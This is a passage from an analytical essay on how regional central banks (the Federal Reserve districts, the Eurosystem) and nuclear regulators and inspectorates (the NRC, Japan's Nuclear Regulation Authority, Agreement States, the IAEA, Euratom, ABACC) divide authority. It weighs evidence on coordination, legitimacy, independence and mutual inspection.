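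Chicago had understandable reasons to refuse. It had to meet its own legal minimum, and gold lent to New York would not be available if depositors in Chicago panicked next. Chicago would also have borne the whole risk of a loan that benefited the entire country. The system had enough gold, and the Board had the authority to move it. The system failed because twelve separate institutions owned the gold and the Board was slow to overrule them.

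### What changed in 1935

In 1933, Congress had already weakened the Reserve Banks' freedom to act alone by requiring any Reserve Bank that stayed out of an open market operation to explain itself to the Board. Marriner Eccles, Roosevelt's choice to lead the Board, wanted to go much further and turn the Reserve Banks into its branches. *Some Historical Reflections on the Governance of the Federal Reserve* (Bordo 2015) describes how Carter Glass, who helped write the 1913 act, prevented this in the Senate. The Banking Act of 1935 centralized most of the important decisions but left the Reserve Banks a role in them.

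| Decision | Before the reforms of the 1930s | After the 1935 act |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Setting discount rates | Each Reserve Bank, with disputed powers for the Board | Each Reserve Bank proposes a rate, and the Board in effect decides |
| Buying and selling government securities | The Reserve Banks, each of which could stay out | A national committee, whose decisions bind every Reserve Bank |
| Choosing the head of a Reserve Bank | The bank's directors | The bank's directors, with the Board's approval |
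| Dealing with foreign central banks | Mostly the New York bank | The Board |
| Lending to a particular commercial bank | The Reserve Bank for its region | The Reserve Bank for its region |

The national committee is the Federal Open Market Committee (FOMC). Its voting members are the seven members of the Board and five of the twelve Reserve Bank heads, now called presidents. New York has had a permanent vote since 1942, and the other eleven banks take turns with the remaining four. All twelve presidents attend and speak. The Reserve Banks kept their directors, stock and research staff, and they still examine commercial banks on the Board's behalf.

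The Treasury still dominated monetary policy after the 1935 act centralised the system, even though the act removed the Treasury secretary from the Board and gave its members 14-year terms. In March 1937, Treasury Secretary Henry Morgenthau interrupted an FOMC meeting to demand that the Federal Reserve support the price of government bonds. The president of the New York bank objected to doing the Treasury's bidding but lost the argument.

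In 1950 his successor, Allan Sproul, proposed raising interest rates against the Treasury's wishes and lost by one vote. The Treasury gave way the following year. So a regional official led the campaign for independence, though the Board's chairmen and members also played a part, according to Wheelock and to Bordo and Prescott.

### The line through Mississippi

The boundary between the Atlanta and St. Louis Federal Reserve districts runs through Mississippi. Banks in the southern part of the state belonged to the Atlanta district and those in the northern part to the St. Louis district. Gary Richardson and William Troost used this boundary in *Monetary Intervention Mitigated Banking Panics during the Great Depression* (2009) to test whether a central bank's response to a panic made a difference.

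The comparison is useful because the two halves of the state had the same laws and similar farming economies, but their Reserve Banks disagreed about when to lend. Atlanta favored lending freely to banks in trouble during a panic. St. Louis followed the real bills doctrine, under which a central bank should lend less when business slows, because there are fewer sound commercial loans to lend against. In November 1930 Caldwell and Company, a large financial firm in Tennessee, collapsed and set off runs on banks across the South. Atlanta quickly increased its lending, but St. Louis did not.

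In July 1930, 135 banks were open in the part of Mississippi in the Atlanta Federal Reserve district, and 165 in the part in the St. Louis district. A year later, the Atlanta side had lost about 10 per cent of its banks, leaving 121, and the St. Louis side had lost 20 per cent, leaving 132. Richardson and Troost also found that on the Atlanta side lending held up better, trade fell less and recovery began earlier. St. Louis moved towards Atlanta's policy in mid-1931, after which the two sides fared more alike.

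This is much stronger evidence than a comparison between two countries. Hidden differences between northern and southern Mississippi could still explain some of the gap, but only if they began to matter during the panic and stopped mattering when St. Louis changed its policy. The study covers a single panic among a few hundred mostly small banks. It also tests emergency lending, not the number of central banks, so any conclusion about regional authority requires a further inference.

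If a central body had applied one policy to all of Mississippi, and both halves had lost banks at the Atlanta rate, about 31 of the 300 banks would have closed. At the St. Louis rate, 60 would have closed. The number of open banks actually fell by 47. If the central body had been equally likely to choose either policy, the average loss would have been about 46, almost the same. In this simple calculation, regional variety did not improve the expected result, but it ruled out the worst one and showed which policy worked.

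That lesson came from harm to people on the St. Louis side. A shopkeeper whose bank failed because it was on that side had no say in the policy and probably little idea that a different one existed. Letting regional banks follow different policies is easiest to defend as an experiment when someone compares the results quickly and the bank with the worse policy can change course. St. Louis took more than half a year to change course, and the system as a whole kept making serious mistakes until 1933.

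The Board was more attached to the real bills doctrine than the New York Fed was. If Congress had given the Board full control in 1930, it might well have imposed something like the St. Louis policy on both halves of Mississippi.

### Structure or ideas?

Between 1930 and 1933 the American money supply and price level both fell by about a third, and thousands of banks failed. Economists still disagree about how much the Federal Reserve's structure was to blame.

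Bordo and Prescott conclude that the regional structure "prevented useful coordination" and that the errors came from both structure and mistaken ideas. Friedman and Schwartz put more weight on structure and leadership. They thought Strong would have prevented the worst if he had lived, and they supported the centralisation of 1935. The economic historian Barry Eichengreen also supported the change, arguing that competition between the Reserve Banks for gold made them do too little to fight the Depression.

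Wheelock argues that structure was not the principal cause. In his view, the Federal Reserve was committed to the gold standard and judged its policy by misleading signs. Officials saw that interest rates were low and that banks were borrowing little from them, and concluded that money was already easy. But when prices are falling, even a low interest rate can be a heavy burden. If someone borrows $100 at 3 per cent and prices fall by 10 per cent over the year, the $103 they repay buys as much as about $114 did when they took out the loan.

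His best evidence comes from after 1935. In the 1960s and 1970s, a much more centralised Federal Reserve relied on the same indicators and made the opposite mistake. Many officials thought policy was tight because interest rates were rising, but rapid growth in the money supply was feeding inflation. Centralisation had evidently not corrected the underlying theory.

That is a convincing argument that a central body can be wrong. It doesn't show that structure was unimportant in the Depression, and Wheelock doesn't claim that it was. He accepts that separate gold reserves and a weak Board made policy too tight, especially in the banking crises of 1931 and 1933, so the two accounts are closer than they first appear. Bad theory explains why officials in most of the system saw little need to act in 1930, but it explains much less about March 1933, when New York knew what it needed and another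 Reserve Bank would not provide it.

Bordo challenges the view that faulty ideas alone explain the Federal Reserve's failures. If it kept its faulty theory until after the inflation of the 1970s, it is unclear what would have made it do better in the 1930s without a reorganisation. The end of the gold standard may have done so, by removing a constraint that no committee could have lifted by vote. Roosevelt loosened the dollar's link to gold in 1933 and 1934, just before Congress centralised the system, so the recovery that followed cannot show whether the reorganisation was necessary.

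The regional banks did eventually help correct the theory. In the 1960s the St. Louis bank, which had been cautious in 1930, became the main critic of the Board's methods. Its president, Darryl Francis, and its research director, Homer Jones, argued that the Federal Reserve could reduce inflation by controlling the growth of money. Some Board members wanted everyone in the system to express the same view, but the chairman did not strictly enforce this. In 1979 a new chairman, Paul Volcker, adopted an approach close to what St. Louis had recommended, and inflation had fallen sharply by the mid-1980s.

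Bordo and Prescott see this as an important benefit of keeping regional banks inside a central system. Their history suggests that it came about partly because the chairman, William McChesney Martin, abolished a small executive committee in 1955 that had made most of the decisions. All twelve bank presidents then needed to form opinions on national policy, and by 1961 six of them were professional economists.

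The argument is plausible, though Prescott and Wheelock, who makes a similar one, both worked at regional banks, in Cleveland and St. Louis respectively. Policymakers took well over a decade to follow the advice. Regional research kept a dissenting idea under discussion, but inflation was the main reason policymakers eventually accepted it.

### Do regional banks make the system more legitimate?

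Judge and Menand defend the Reserve Banks by separating three things that regional bodies can do: set different policies for different regions, contribute to a single national policy, or carry out a national policy locally. They think the Federal Reserve should do less of the first and keep the other two, which they believe increase its perceived legitimacy. People outside Washington have officials nearby who can explain decisions and pass on complaints.

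Regional influence in the Federal Reserve has taken several forms. Jeffrey Lacker, president of the Richmond bank from 2004 to 2017, dissented in 15 of his 32 votes on the Federal Open Market Committee (FOMC). The Minneapolis bank added reports on workers and on businesses owned by women and minorities to the regional survey that FOMC members read before meetings. During the 2008 financial crisis, the chairman, Ben Bernanke, began buying mortgage securities on a large scale without a formal vote. Several Reserve Bank presidents objected to the procedure, and he promised to seek the committee's approval for such changes in future.

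The last example concerns throughput legitimacy, since the presidents objected to how Bernanke made the decision, not its content. But it shows only that insiders checked other insiders. Judge and Menand concede that some of the benefits they describe are hard to prove, and they have no direct measure of whether regional banks make citizens more willing to accept interest rates they dislike.

Judge and Menand object to regional variation in decisions about "master accounts", which banks need to use the national payment system directly. Each Reserve Bank decides on the applications it receives. Custodia, a Wyoming bank that planned to serve cryptocurrency businesses, waited two years before the Kansas City Reserve Bank turned it down. An account at any Reserve Bank gives access to the same national system, so one lenient decision could create risks for the whole country. Judge and Menand would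 give these decisions to the Board, or at least let applicants appeal to it for a fresh decision.

Conti-Brown goes further and calls the Reserve Banks "opaque and unaccountable" at best and unconstitutional at worst. Their leaders help set policy for the entire country, but neither the president nor Congress chooses them. He also argues that Reserve Bank presidents with close ties to commercial banks are less likely to police them. He would prefer that the Board appoint Reserve Bank presidents and be able to dismiss them at will, which would make them its senior staff.

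Congress already reduced commercial bankers' influence in 2010, when it barred directors who represent member banks from voting on a Reserve Bank's president. But member banks still elect three of the six directors who do vote. There is also some doubt about whether federal laws on administrative procedure and freedom of information cover the Reserve Banks. Judge and Menand want Congress to apply both laws to all twelve, so on transparency they agree with much of Conti-Brown's criticism.

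The remaining disagreement is about input legitimacy. Judge and Menand think people have a voice when officials from different regions take part in a decision, while Conti-Brown thinks they have one when politicians they elected choose the officials, directly or through appointees. Conti-Brown has the stronger case on formal accountability, because an official does not represent the residents of Cleveland merely by living there. But his reform would also remove a barrier to elected politicians' influence over interest rates, and recent events have made that barrier more important.

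### The argument in 2026

President Donald Trump has pressed the Federal Reserve to cut interest rates and tried to dismiss a Board member, Lisa Cook, over allegations of mortgage fraud that she denies. AP's *Unorthodox leadership change at the Fed* (2026) reported in April that the courts had so far let her stay. Three of the seven Board members were Trump appointees, and a fourth would give them a majority. Jerome Powell, whose term as chairman was ending, announced that he would remain on the Board for a time because of the administration's legal attacks on the Fed.

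In this situation the Reserve Bank presidents are a safeguard, though a limited one. No politician appoints them, and they hold five of the twelve votes on the FOMC. But the Board approves their appointments and, as Judge and Menand note, may be able to remove them without cause. A US president who gained control of the Board could therefore use it to pressure the regional banks. Conti-Brown's proposal would make this easier by settling the legal doubt in the Board's favour.

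Kevin Warsh, who had promised "regime change", became chairman in May. Before he took office, The Straits Times' *Warsh ‘regime change’ faces steep hurdles at sprawling US central bank* noted that a chairman could discourage Reserve Bank presidents from giving so many speeches, but that only Congress could change the Federal Reserve Act. Board member Christopher Waller has offered the most definite plan, which is to combine the banks' back-office work, such as human resources and information technology. He says that economic research and contact with local businesses should stay regional, and that the presidents will decide what to combine.

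Some officials still fear that moving office work to Washington will move authority there too, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Waller’s push to shake up Fed stirs fears over regional autonomy*. Loretta Mester, a former president of the Cleveland bank, urged the Reserve Banks to assert themselves. In June it was unclear whether any of the changes would happen. The concern is reasonable, but sharing a payroll system does not by itself change who votes. The effect on authority would depend more on who controlled the budgets and staff that the presidents rely on for independent advice.

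The case for consolidation rests partly on cost. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has called the Reserve Banks "a management disaster", and the Washington Free Beacon's *New Fed Chair Has Chance to Right-Size ‘Disaster’ of Bloated Staff* contrasted the Federal Reserve's 24,179 staff with a little over 5,000 at the European Central Bank (ECB). That comparison is misleading because the ECB leaves most of the work to national central banks, and Germany's alone has 10,333 staff, according to the same article.

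### One currency and many national banks

The ECB's Governing Council sets a single monetary policy for the euro area. The national central banks carry it out, lending to commercial banks and buying securities under the ECB's instructions. Together with the ECB, they form the Eurosystem. Wheelock compared the Governing Council with the FOMC, since both bring together a central board and the heads of regional banks. Eichengreen saw the early Federal Reserve as a warning for Europe and suggested that national central banks should become just branch offices, if they survived at all.

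European governments did not follow that advice. The six members of the ECB's Executive Board have permanent votes, and since 2015 the national governors have shared 15 votes in rotation. The governors of the five countries with the largest economies and financial sectors share four of those votes, and the other governors, 16 since Bulgaria adopted the euro in January 2026, share eleven. Germany's governor can therefore vote four-fifths of the time and Malta's about two-thirds, although Germany has well over a hundred times as many people. The Executive Board has less than a third of the votes, whereas the Federal Reserve's Board has seven out of twelve.

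Governors are supposed to vote for the good of the euro area, not as delegates of their countries. The rule would be hard to enforce, but equal voting is easier to defend if governors follow it, because they are then acting as experts on a common problem. If they vote for national interests, equal voting gives small countries far more influence per person than large ones.

The Eurosystem has also avoided the problem that the Federal Reserve faced in March 1933. When depositors move money from Italy to Germany, the payment system automatically records a debt for Italy's central bank and a claim for Germany's, the Bundesbank. The Bundesbank has no opportunity to refuse a loan. During the euro crisis that began in 2010, these balances grew to hundreds of billions of euros, and payments between countries continued. National central banks can still give emergency loans to their own troubled banks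 at their own risk, unless the Governing Council blocks them by a two-thirds vote.

Central decisions nonetheless depend on national institutions that can challenge them. In 2015 the ECB began a large programme of government bond purchases to raise very low inflation. National central banks made most of the purchases, largely of their own countries' bonds, and would have borne most of any losses. A group of Germans complained to their Constitutional Court that the ECB had gone beyond monetary policy. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2018 that the programme was lawful.

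In May 2020 the German court refused to accept that ruling. It held that the Court of Justice had not properly examined whether the programme was proportionate, and that the ECB had not shown that it weighed the monetary benefits against the effects on savers, house prices and public debt. The German court had authority over the Bundesbank but not the ECB, so it ruled that the Bundesbank would have to stop taking part unless the Governing Council showed within three months that the programme was proportionate.

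The ECB let the Bundesbank give the German government and parliament documents about the ECB's reasoning. In July the parliament declared itself satisfied, and the Bundesbank carried on buying bonds. The European Commission later began legal proceedings against Germany for defying the Court of Justice, but dropped them in December 2021 after the German government affirmed the primacy of EU law.

The ruling got German legislators a fuller explanation of a policy that affected their voters, which improved accountability. It also threatened to take the largest national central bank out of a common policy during the first months of the Covid-19 pandemic. If courts in several countries had also ruled on the policy and reached different conclusions, the euro area's national central banks could have ended up following different monetary policies while officially sharing one.

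The Federal Reserve is less exposed to a challenge of this kind. Its districts cross state lines and split some states, such as Mississippi, so no Reserve Bank has a state government or constitutional court behind it. A national central bank in the euro system has a stronger claim to speak for a particular people because it belongs to a single country, and that country's courts can stop it from carrying out a decision made for the whole euro area.

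## What do nuclear institutions show about dividing authority?

Nuclear institutions divide authority in more varied ways than regional central banks, which share the single job of running a common monetary policy. Governments have separated the promotion of nuclear power from its regulation, and the American federal regulator has handed some of its licensing to states. Global and regional inspectors check the same plants for diversion of material to weapons. National regulators remain responsible for reactor safety and review each other's work.

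### One agency for promotion and safety

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 allowed American companies to build nuclear power stations. It also made the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) responsible for both encouraging the new industry and regulating its safety. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) later took over safety regulation. According to the NRC's *Our History*, the AEC tried to protect the public without imposing requirements heavy enough to hold back the industry's growth.

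The Atomic Energy Commission's (AEC) jobs of promoting and regulating nuclear power conflicted because the same five commissioners were responsible for both. If they ordered an expensive safety change, they slowed the industry they were supposed to build up. In 1961 the AEC put its regulators under a separate director, and in 1963 it moved them to another site, but the commissioners remained in charge of both jobs.

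According to the NRC, critics in the 1960s attacked the AEC's rules on radiation, reactor safety, plant siting and environmental protection. Two scientists at an AEC laboratory, John Gofman and Arthur Tamplin, argued publicly that its radiation limits would allow far too many cancers. In 1971 a federal court found that the AEC had neglected its duties under a new environmental law. At hearings that began in 1972, engineers from the AEC and its laboratories admitted doubts about the emergency cooling systems of reactors the AEC was already licensing.

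The US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) both promoted and regulated nuclear power, so when it called a reactor safe, people could not tell whether it was speaking as a regulator or as a promoter. This made even its correct assurances hard to believe. In 1973 the AEC itself asked for the two roles to be separated by law, and by 1974 both supporters and critics of nuclear power wanted this.

President Gerald Ford signed the Energy Reorganization Act on 11 October 1974. The two agencies it created started on 19 January 1975, according to *Atomic Fission*, an official history (Wellock and Boyle, 2025). The NRC took over regulation. The Energy Research and Development Administration took over research and promotion, and became part of the Department of Energy (DOE) in 1977. The act separated regulation from promotion, but it also centralised energy research that had been scattered among departments.

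The split did not by itself produce a vigilant regulator. In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. A presidential commission led by John Kemeny found that some of the AEC's promotional attitude survived in the NRC, which had inherited the AEC's regulatory staff. The commission recommended replacing the five NRC commissioners with a single administrator. President Jimmy Carter kept the five-member structure but gave the chairman more power, especially in emergencies.

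In a blog post, the NRC (2014) credited the separation with "ensuring credible oversight of the nuclear industry". The agency was assessing itself, and its claim is hard to test. Support for nuclear power fell after Three Mile Island, so later polls cannot isolate the separation's effect on perceived legitimacy. The better evidence is that both supporters and opponents of the industry asked for the separation.

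### Japan separates its regulator

Until 2012, Japan's Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry both promoted nuclear power and regulated it, through its Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency. A commission in the Cabinet Office was supposed to double-check the agency's work. On 11 March 2011 a tsunami flooded the Fukushima Daiichi power station, and three reactors melted down.

*The Importance of an Independent Nuclear Safety Regulator* (Bowen and Ponangi, 2026) summarises a private discussion among former NRC commissioners and senior staff. One participant said that engineers at TEPCO, the owner of the Fukushima plant, had known of the risk of a 16-metre tsunami and that the regulator had not acted. But TEPCO gave the regulator its estimate only four days before the disaster. A regulator outside the ministry would not have had that figure any sooner, though a more demanding one might have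 insisted on such a study years earlier.

A parliamentary inquiry called the accident man-made and blamed collusion between the government, the regulators and TEPCO. In September 2012 Japan opened the Nuclear Regulation Authority, a five-member commission outside the industry ministry. It also took over work from several other bodies, including the Cabinet Office commission's safety reviews. A "no return" rule was meant to stop its staff from going back to ministries that promote nuclear power. Japan therefore separated safety regulation from promotion, but centralised it in a single body that it hoped would be stronger than the two weak checks it replaced.

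Japan's Nuclear Regulation Authority applied tougher standards to existing plants in 2013, and in 2024 it refused to let a reactor at Tsuruga restart because there might be an active fault beneath it. But its approval has not always been enough for a reactor to operate. In 2016 a district court halted two reactors at Takahama that the authority had cleared. In 2017 the authority found that two reactors at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa met its standards, but they stayed shut, at first because of security failings. Their operator, TEPCO, then waited for the consent of the prefecture's governor, which is customary but not legally required.

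According to another participant in the discussion Bowen and Ponangi summarise, it took Japan years to restart just 25 per cent of the fleet that was operating at the start of 2011. A strict regulator and a distrustful public would each slow restarts, so the pace is poor evidence about either. The Takahama and Kashiwazaki-Kariwa cases are more informative because courts or local politicians held the plants back even after the regulator had given its approval.

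The separation is not secure either. In 2023 parliament moved the limit on how long reactors may operate from the law administered by the safety authority to one administered by the industry ministry. The authority's members had voted four to one to accept the change. The authority still inspects old reactors, but the ministry, which promotes nuclear power, now helps decide how long they may operate.

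### The 2025 order on the American regulator

In May 2025 President Donald Trump signed an executive order that brought promotion and regulation closer together without merging the agencies. *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Federal Register, 2025) makes "facilitating nuclear power while ensuring reactor safety" part of the NRC's mission. It gives the NRC 18 months to decide on a new reactor and one year to decide whether an existing reactor may keep operating. It also calls for staff cuts, though licensing teams could grow, and for a complete revision of the NRC's rules by November 2026.

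The order bases its case against the NRC on the fact that the United States authorised 133 reactors between 1954 and 1978 that were later completed, while only two authorised since then have entered commercial operation. Three former NRC chairs, quoted in Exchange Monitor's *RadWaste & Materials Monitor Vol. 18 No. 27*, replied that the NRC had licensed nearly 50 reactors since Three Mile Island. Both claims can be true because most of those 50 would have had construction permits before the accident and needed only operating licences. In *How the NRC lost its independence* (Camacho, 2026), safety advocates blame the lack of construction on cheap natural gas and a shortage of finance. The order's comparison cannot separate the effects of these factors from those of regulation.

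Congress had already asked for some of this in the ADVANCE Act of 2024, which the order quotes. The act required the NRC to regulate efficiently and not limit nuclear power unnecessarily. The three former chairs praised that law. They condemned the White House's later actions because of who was directing the NRC, not because they opposed reform.

A February 2025 order had already required the White House to review significant rules from independent agencies. Camacho reports that, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the president makes the decision when the NRC and the reviewers cannot agree. A participant in a discussion summarised by Bowen and Ponangi thought the law still requires a majority of commissioners to approve any rule, but could not say what would happen in practice. The public might never learn how a disagreement was resolved, because drafts now appear only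 after the two sides have reached agreement. That weakens throughput legitimacy, which depends on how decisions are made, even if every rule turns out well.

The DOE, the promoter in the 1974 design, has also gained influence. One of its legal advisers sits on a steering committee that recommends changes to the NRC. In January 2026 the energy secretary dropped the DOE's requirement to keep radiation exposure "as low as reasonably achievable". According to Camacho, he described this in his memo as a way to advance talks with the NRC about relaxing the NRC's standards. In July the NRC proposed dropping the same principle, as reported in WPLG's *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation* (2026).

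By late 2026 some of the order's changes had become final rules.

- In October the NRC let companies that want to build commercial reactors reuse test results and analysis from DOE and military demonstration projects. FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD* reported nearly 140 comments, some from people who feared that the NRC would stop making its own checks. The NRC replied that it would still review every application independently.
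- In November it set deadlines for hearings in which opponents contest a licence. According to the National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear* (2026), it dropped a proposal to restrict representation by people who are not lawyers.
- Later that month it published a rule that confines its independent safety committee to the reviews the NRC considers legally necessary. Unless the NRC receives significant objections, the committee will lose its regular review of safety research from February 2027, The Vanguard USA's *NRC Narrows ACRS Reviews, Sets a Seven-Member Minimum* (2026) reported. The committee's own chairman supported the change.

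The main licensing overhaul took longer. The order set a February 2026 deadline for proposals, but the NRC did not issue its 553-page proposal until about July (Patel, 2026, *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*). White House review has itself caused delay. The commissioners were ready to publish a draft rule on fusion in May 2025, but it was still unpublished nine months later.

In the first year of Trump's term, the NRC lost more than a tenth of its staff and Trump removed one of its commissioners. Another commissioner, Bradley Crowell, told Congress that the most experienced people had left, according to FedScoop. The chairman, Ho Nieh, told another hearing that the agency was not under attack (Portuondo, 2026, *'Not under attack'*). Nobody can yet judge the effect on safety. One former official in the Columbia University discussion saw no immediate danger but worried about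 problems that might appear after those responsible had left office.

The NRC is formally as separate from the DOE as it was from the DOE's predecessor in 1975, but its independence has changed. The DOE has also begun approving test reactors itself, which creates a new risk of forum shopping. A company that wants to sell electricity commercially still needs NRC approval. But if the NRC comes to accept the DOE's findings without much scrutiny, developers will be able to choose which agency's judgement counts.

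### Federal and state regulators

The NRC regulates radioactive materials as well as reactors. Hospitals use these materials to treat cancer, and builders use gauges containing them to measure how densely they have packed soil. Since 1959, federal law has let the regulator hand authority over such materials to a state that signs an agreement. The state then issues licences, inspects their holders and punishes violations.

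Indiana became the 41st Agreement State on 30 September 2026, when it took over about 213 radioactive materials licences, according to Newsroom America's *Indiana Becomes 41st Agreement State, Takes Over Radioactive Materials Oversight* (2026). The NRC's *Results of the Annual Count of Active Radioactive Material Licenses* (2026) listed 14,916 state licences and 1,824 federal ones in March. It counted 185 in Indiana, and moving those to state oversight raises the states' share from 89 to 90 per cent.

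The NRC keeps authority over all power and research reactors and the plants that make their fuel, according to its *Backgrounder on Agreement States*. This division fits the theory of spillovers fairly well. A reactor accident could contaminate several states, and few people have the expertise to prevent one. A badly run X-ray clinic mostly harms its own patients and staff, and its state already regulates the X-ray machines.

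To join, a state first sends a letter of intent from its governor. It then submits its laws, rules and procedures, with evidence that its staff are qualified. NRC staff check that the programme is "adequate" to protect health and safety and "compatible" with the federal one. If the commissioners agree, the NRC publishes the proposal for four weeks running and answers public comments before the chairman and governor sign the agreement.

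What compatibility requires depends on the rule. States must adopt the basic radiation limits, and rules on matters that cross state lines, in essentially the federal form. They cannot make the basic limits looser or stricter. On many other subjects, state rules need only achieve the same purpose as the federal ones, and may be stricter. Lawyers use the term preemption when federal law displaces state law, and floor preemption when stricter state laws survive.

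That ceiling matters more now that the NRC proposes to loosen its standards. Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, said in WBAA's *Indiana will oversee some radioactive materials under new federal agreement* (2026) that Indiana could not set tighter limits to protect its workers. Minnesota met the same obstacle half a century ago, when it set much lower limits than the AEC on releases from a reactor at Monticello and lost in the federal courts. States can still influence reactors somewhat on other grounds. In 1983 the Supreme Court let California block new plants until there was a way to dispose of their waste, because the state gave an economic reason for the ban.

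The NRC lets states help write the rules they must copy. Its policy, set out in its list of working groups (NRC, 2026), is to give them "early and substantive involvement". This adds some input legitimacy, though a state must still adopt a rule it argued against.

A team of NRC and state staff reviews each programme about every four years and applies the same criteria to the NRC's own programme. The reviewers look at staffing and training, inspections, the quality of licensing decisions, and the response to accidents and complaints. The NRC's *Agreement State Communications for 2026* (2026) lists a March 2026 announcement of longer intervals between reviews for programmes that perform well.

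When a state falls short, the NRC can monitor it more closely or require a formal plan for improvement. It can then put the state on probation, as it did with Georgia in 2013, by writing to the governor and announcing the decision publicly. After that, it can suspend or end the agreement and take the licences back. Idaho returned its authority voluntarily in 1991 and still leaves the job to the NRC.

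The final penalty is less credible against a large state. California had 1,563 licences in March 2026. Taking them back would nearly double the NRC's caseload, which stood at roughly 1,640 after Indiana's transfer, while taking back Vermont's 29 would cause no difficulty. As more states join, fewer federal inspectors are available to take over from a state that fails. The NRC also expects to charge its remaining licence holders higher fees to cover the programme's cost.

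Undercover tests offer a rare comparison of federal and state regulators. In 2007 investigators from the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, invented a company and obtained an NRC licence within 28 days, without any visit to its supposed premises. They also applied in Maryland, an Agreement State, but withdrew when officials said they would inspect the site first. In a later test, published in 2016, one of three attempts succeeded, in an Agreement State. These cases are too few to rank the two levels, but they show that one careless office is a national problem, because a licence from one state lets its holder buy radioactive material from suppliers in others.

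Ordinary forum shopping is less of a concern because a hospital cannot easily move to another state for a friendlier inspector. Governors still promote these agreements mainly for their convenience. Mike Braun of Indiana promised faster permits and lower fees. When Connecticut became the 40th state to join, the NRC's chairman at the time said that local regulators and residents know each other, so there is a "trust factor built in", according to the CT Mirror. That may be true, but nobody seems to have tested it by asking residents before and after a transfer.

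### The plan for international ownership

Preventing the spread of nuclear weapons requires authority above the national level. In 1946 the United States proposed the most centralised arrangement anyone has put forward. A committee under Dean Acheson, then a senior State Department official, had worked out the idea with advisers led by David Lilienthal, then chairman of the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federally owned power company.

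The 1946 Acheson–Lilienthal Report argued that inspecting national plants would fail because a country could run the same plant for electricity and for bombs, so an inspector would have to work out what its managers intended. If an international authority owned all the uranium mines and dangerous plants, inspectors would have a much simpler job, because any such mine or plant that a country ran for itself would be a violation, whatever its purpose.

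When the financier Bernard Baruch presented the plan to the United Nations in June 1946, he added that a country that broke the rules would be punished and that no permanent member of the Security Council could veto the punishment. The United States would keep its atomic bombs until the new controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted countries to ban and destroy the bombs first. It also refused to give up its veto to an organisation in which the United States could count on a majority.

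In December the UN's Atomic Energy Commission approved the plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the Security Council never adopted it. Stalin already had a bomb programme and might have rejected any version, so the failure is little evidence of how well an international owner would have run its mines. It does show that a central body with real power needs the consent of the states it would constrain most, and that their consent can depend on the order in which each side makes concessions.

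Proposals for an international AI agency often take the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) as their model. The IAEA opened in 1957 under a more modest arrangement, in which countries own their plants and the agency inspects them. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, members without nuclear weapons must accept inspections of all their nuclear material.

### Two inspectorates in one plant

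By then, six European countries already had their own inspectors through Euratom, the European Atomic Energy Community, which began work in 1958. Those inspectors now work for the European Commission. Similar to the 1946 plan, Euratom's treaty makes it the legal owner of enriched uranium and plutonium for civil use, but the companies that hold the material keep the right to use it. The European members without nuclear weapons did not want the IAEA to replace the system they had built, so in 1973 they signed a joint agreement under which both bodies inspect.

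Brazil and Argentina took a similar route, although military governments in both countries had pursued secret enrichment programmes. Neither country would join the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which both considered unfair because it lets five countries keep nuclear weapons. In 1991 they founded the Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC). An agreement among the two countries, ABACC and the IAEA then put all nuclear material in both countries under inspection.

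Practice varies between plants, but a joint inspection generally goes as follows.

1. The operator divides the plant into accounting areas and records all nuclear material that enters or leaves each one.
2. The operator reports these figures. In Europe the reports go to the Commission, which passes them to the IAEA. In South America they go through the national authority to ABACC and from there to the IAEA.
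3. The two inspectorates agree on a plan. Some visits coincide with the plant's annual stocktaking, while others come at short notice.
4. At the plant, inspectors compare the operator's records with the reports and count the containers. They choose some at random to weigh and measure. ABACC sends Argentine inspectors to Brazilian plants and Brazilian inspectors to Argentine ones.
5. They take small samples for laboratory analysis, check the seals on stored material and collect camera recordings. The inspectorates can share equipment if each has a way to detect tampering and gets the data it needs.
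6. Each inspectorate draws its own conclusion. The IAEA's staff report to its Board of Governors, which can refer a violation to the UN Security Council.

The fourth step compares the material a plant should have with what inspectors find. Suppose a plant starts the year with 1,000 kilograms, receives 400 and ships 380. It should have 1,020 left. If inspectors find 1,018, they must decide whether measurement error could explain the 2-kilogram difference. For plutonium, the IAEA treats 8 kilograms as roughly the amount at which it can no longer rule out a bomb.

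### Is regional inspection self-inspection?

Critics have long said that a regional inspectorate lets a group of friendly countries inspect itself. The Soviet Union made this objection to Euratom during the treaty negotiations in the 1960s. The objection is serious because the governments that pay the inspectors also own or protect many of the plants.

Officially, the IAEA has to verify independently, using its own measurements and observations. How much protection this gives depends on how IAEA and regional inspectors divide the work. Suppose a thief has emptied 10 of the 200 containers in a store. If inspectors open 42 at random, they have about a 91 per cent chance of finding at least one empty container. If the IAEA opens 21 of those and regional inspectors open the other 21, the chance stays the same as long as the regional team is honest. If the regional team would cover up a theft,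 only the IAEA's 21 count, and the chance falls to about 68 per cent.

So the IAEA can save half the work only by trusting its partner. Opening all 42 itself would remove the risk but also the saving. As a compromise, it can let regional inspectors do much of the measuring while its own staff watch and repeat some measurements, without saying in advance which ones. A partner has less reason to lie if its measurements might be checked. Since 1992 the IAEA and Euratom have attempted this compromise through a policy of avoiding duplicated work while reaching separate conclusions.

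The rivalry between ABACC's members is a further safeguard, because an Argentine inspector has little reason to hide a Brazilian bomb programme. The arrangement would be much weaker if both governments wanted weapons and agreed to ignore each other's work. Each would need only the other's agreement, whereas a similar deal within Euratom would have to be kept secret among many more governments.

Regional bodies have won consent to inspections that the IAEA had not won alone. Brazil and Argentina accepted full inspections in an agreement that took effect in 1994, before Argentina joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1995 and Brazil in 1998. West Germany, Italy and the Benelux countries ratified the treaty in 1975, once they had secured Euratom's role. The causes are harder to separate in South America, because both countries had returned to civilian rule and their presidents had visited each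 other's sensitive plants before ABACC existed. ABACC needed some trust between the two countries to begin with, and then helped that trust last.

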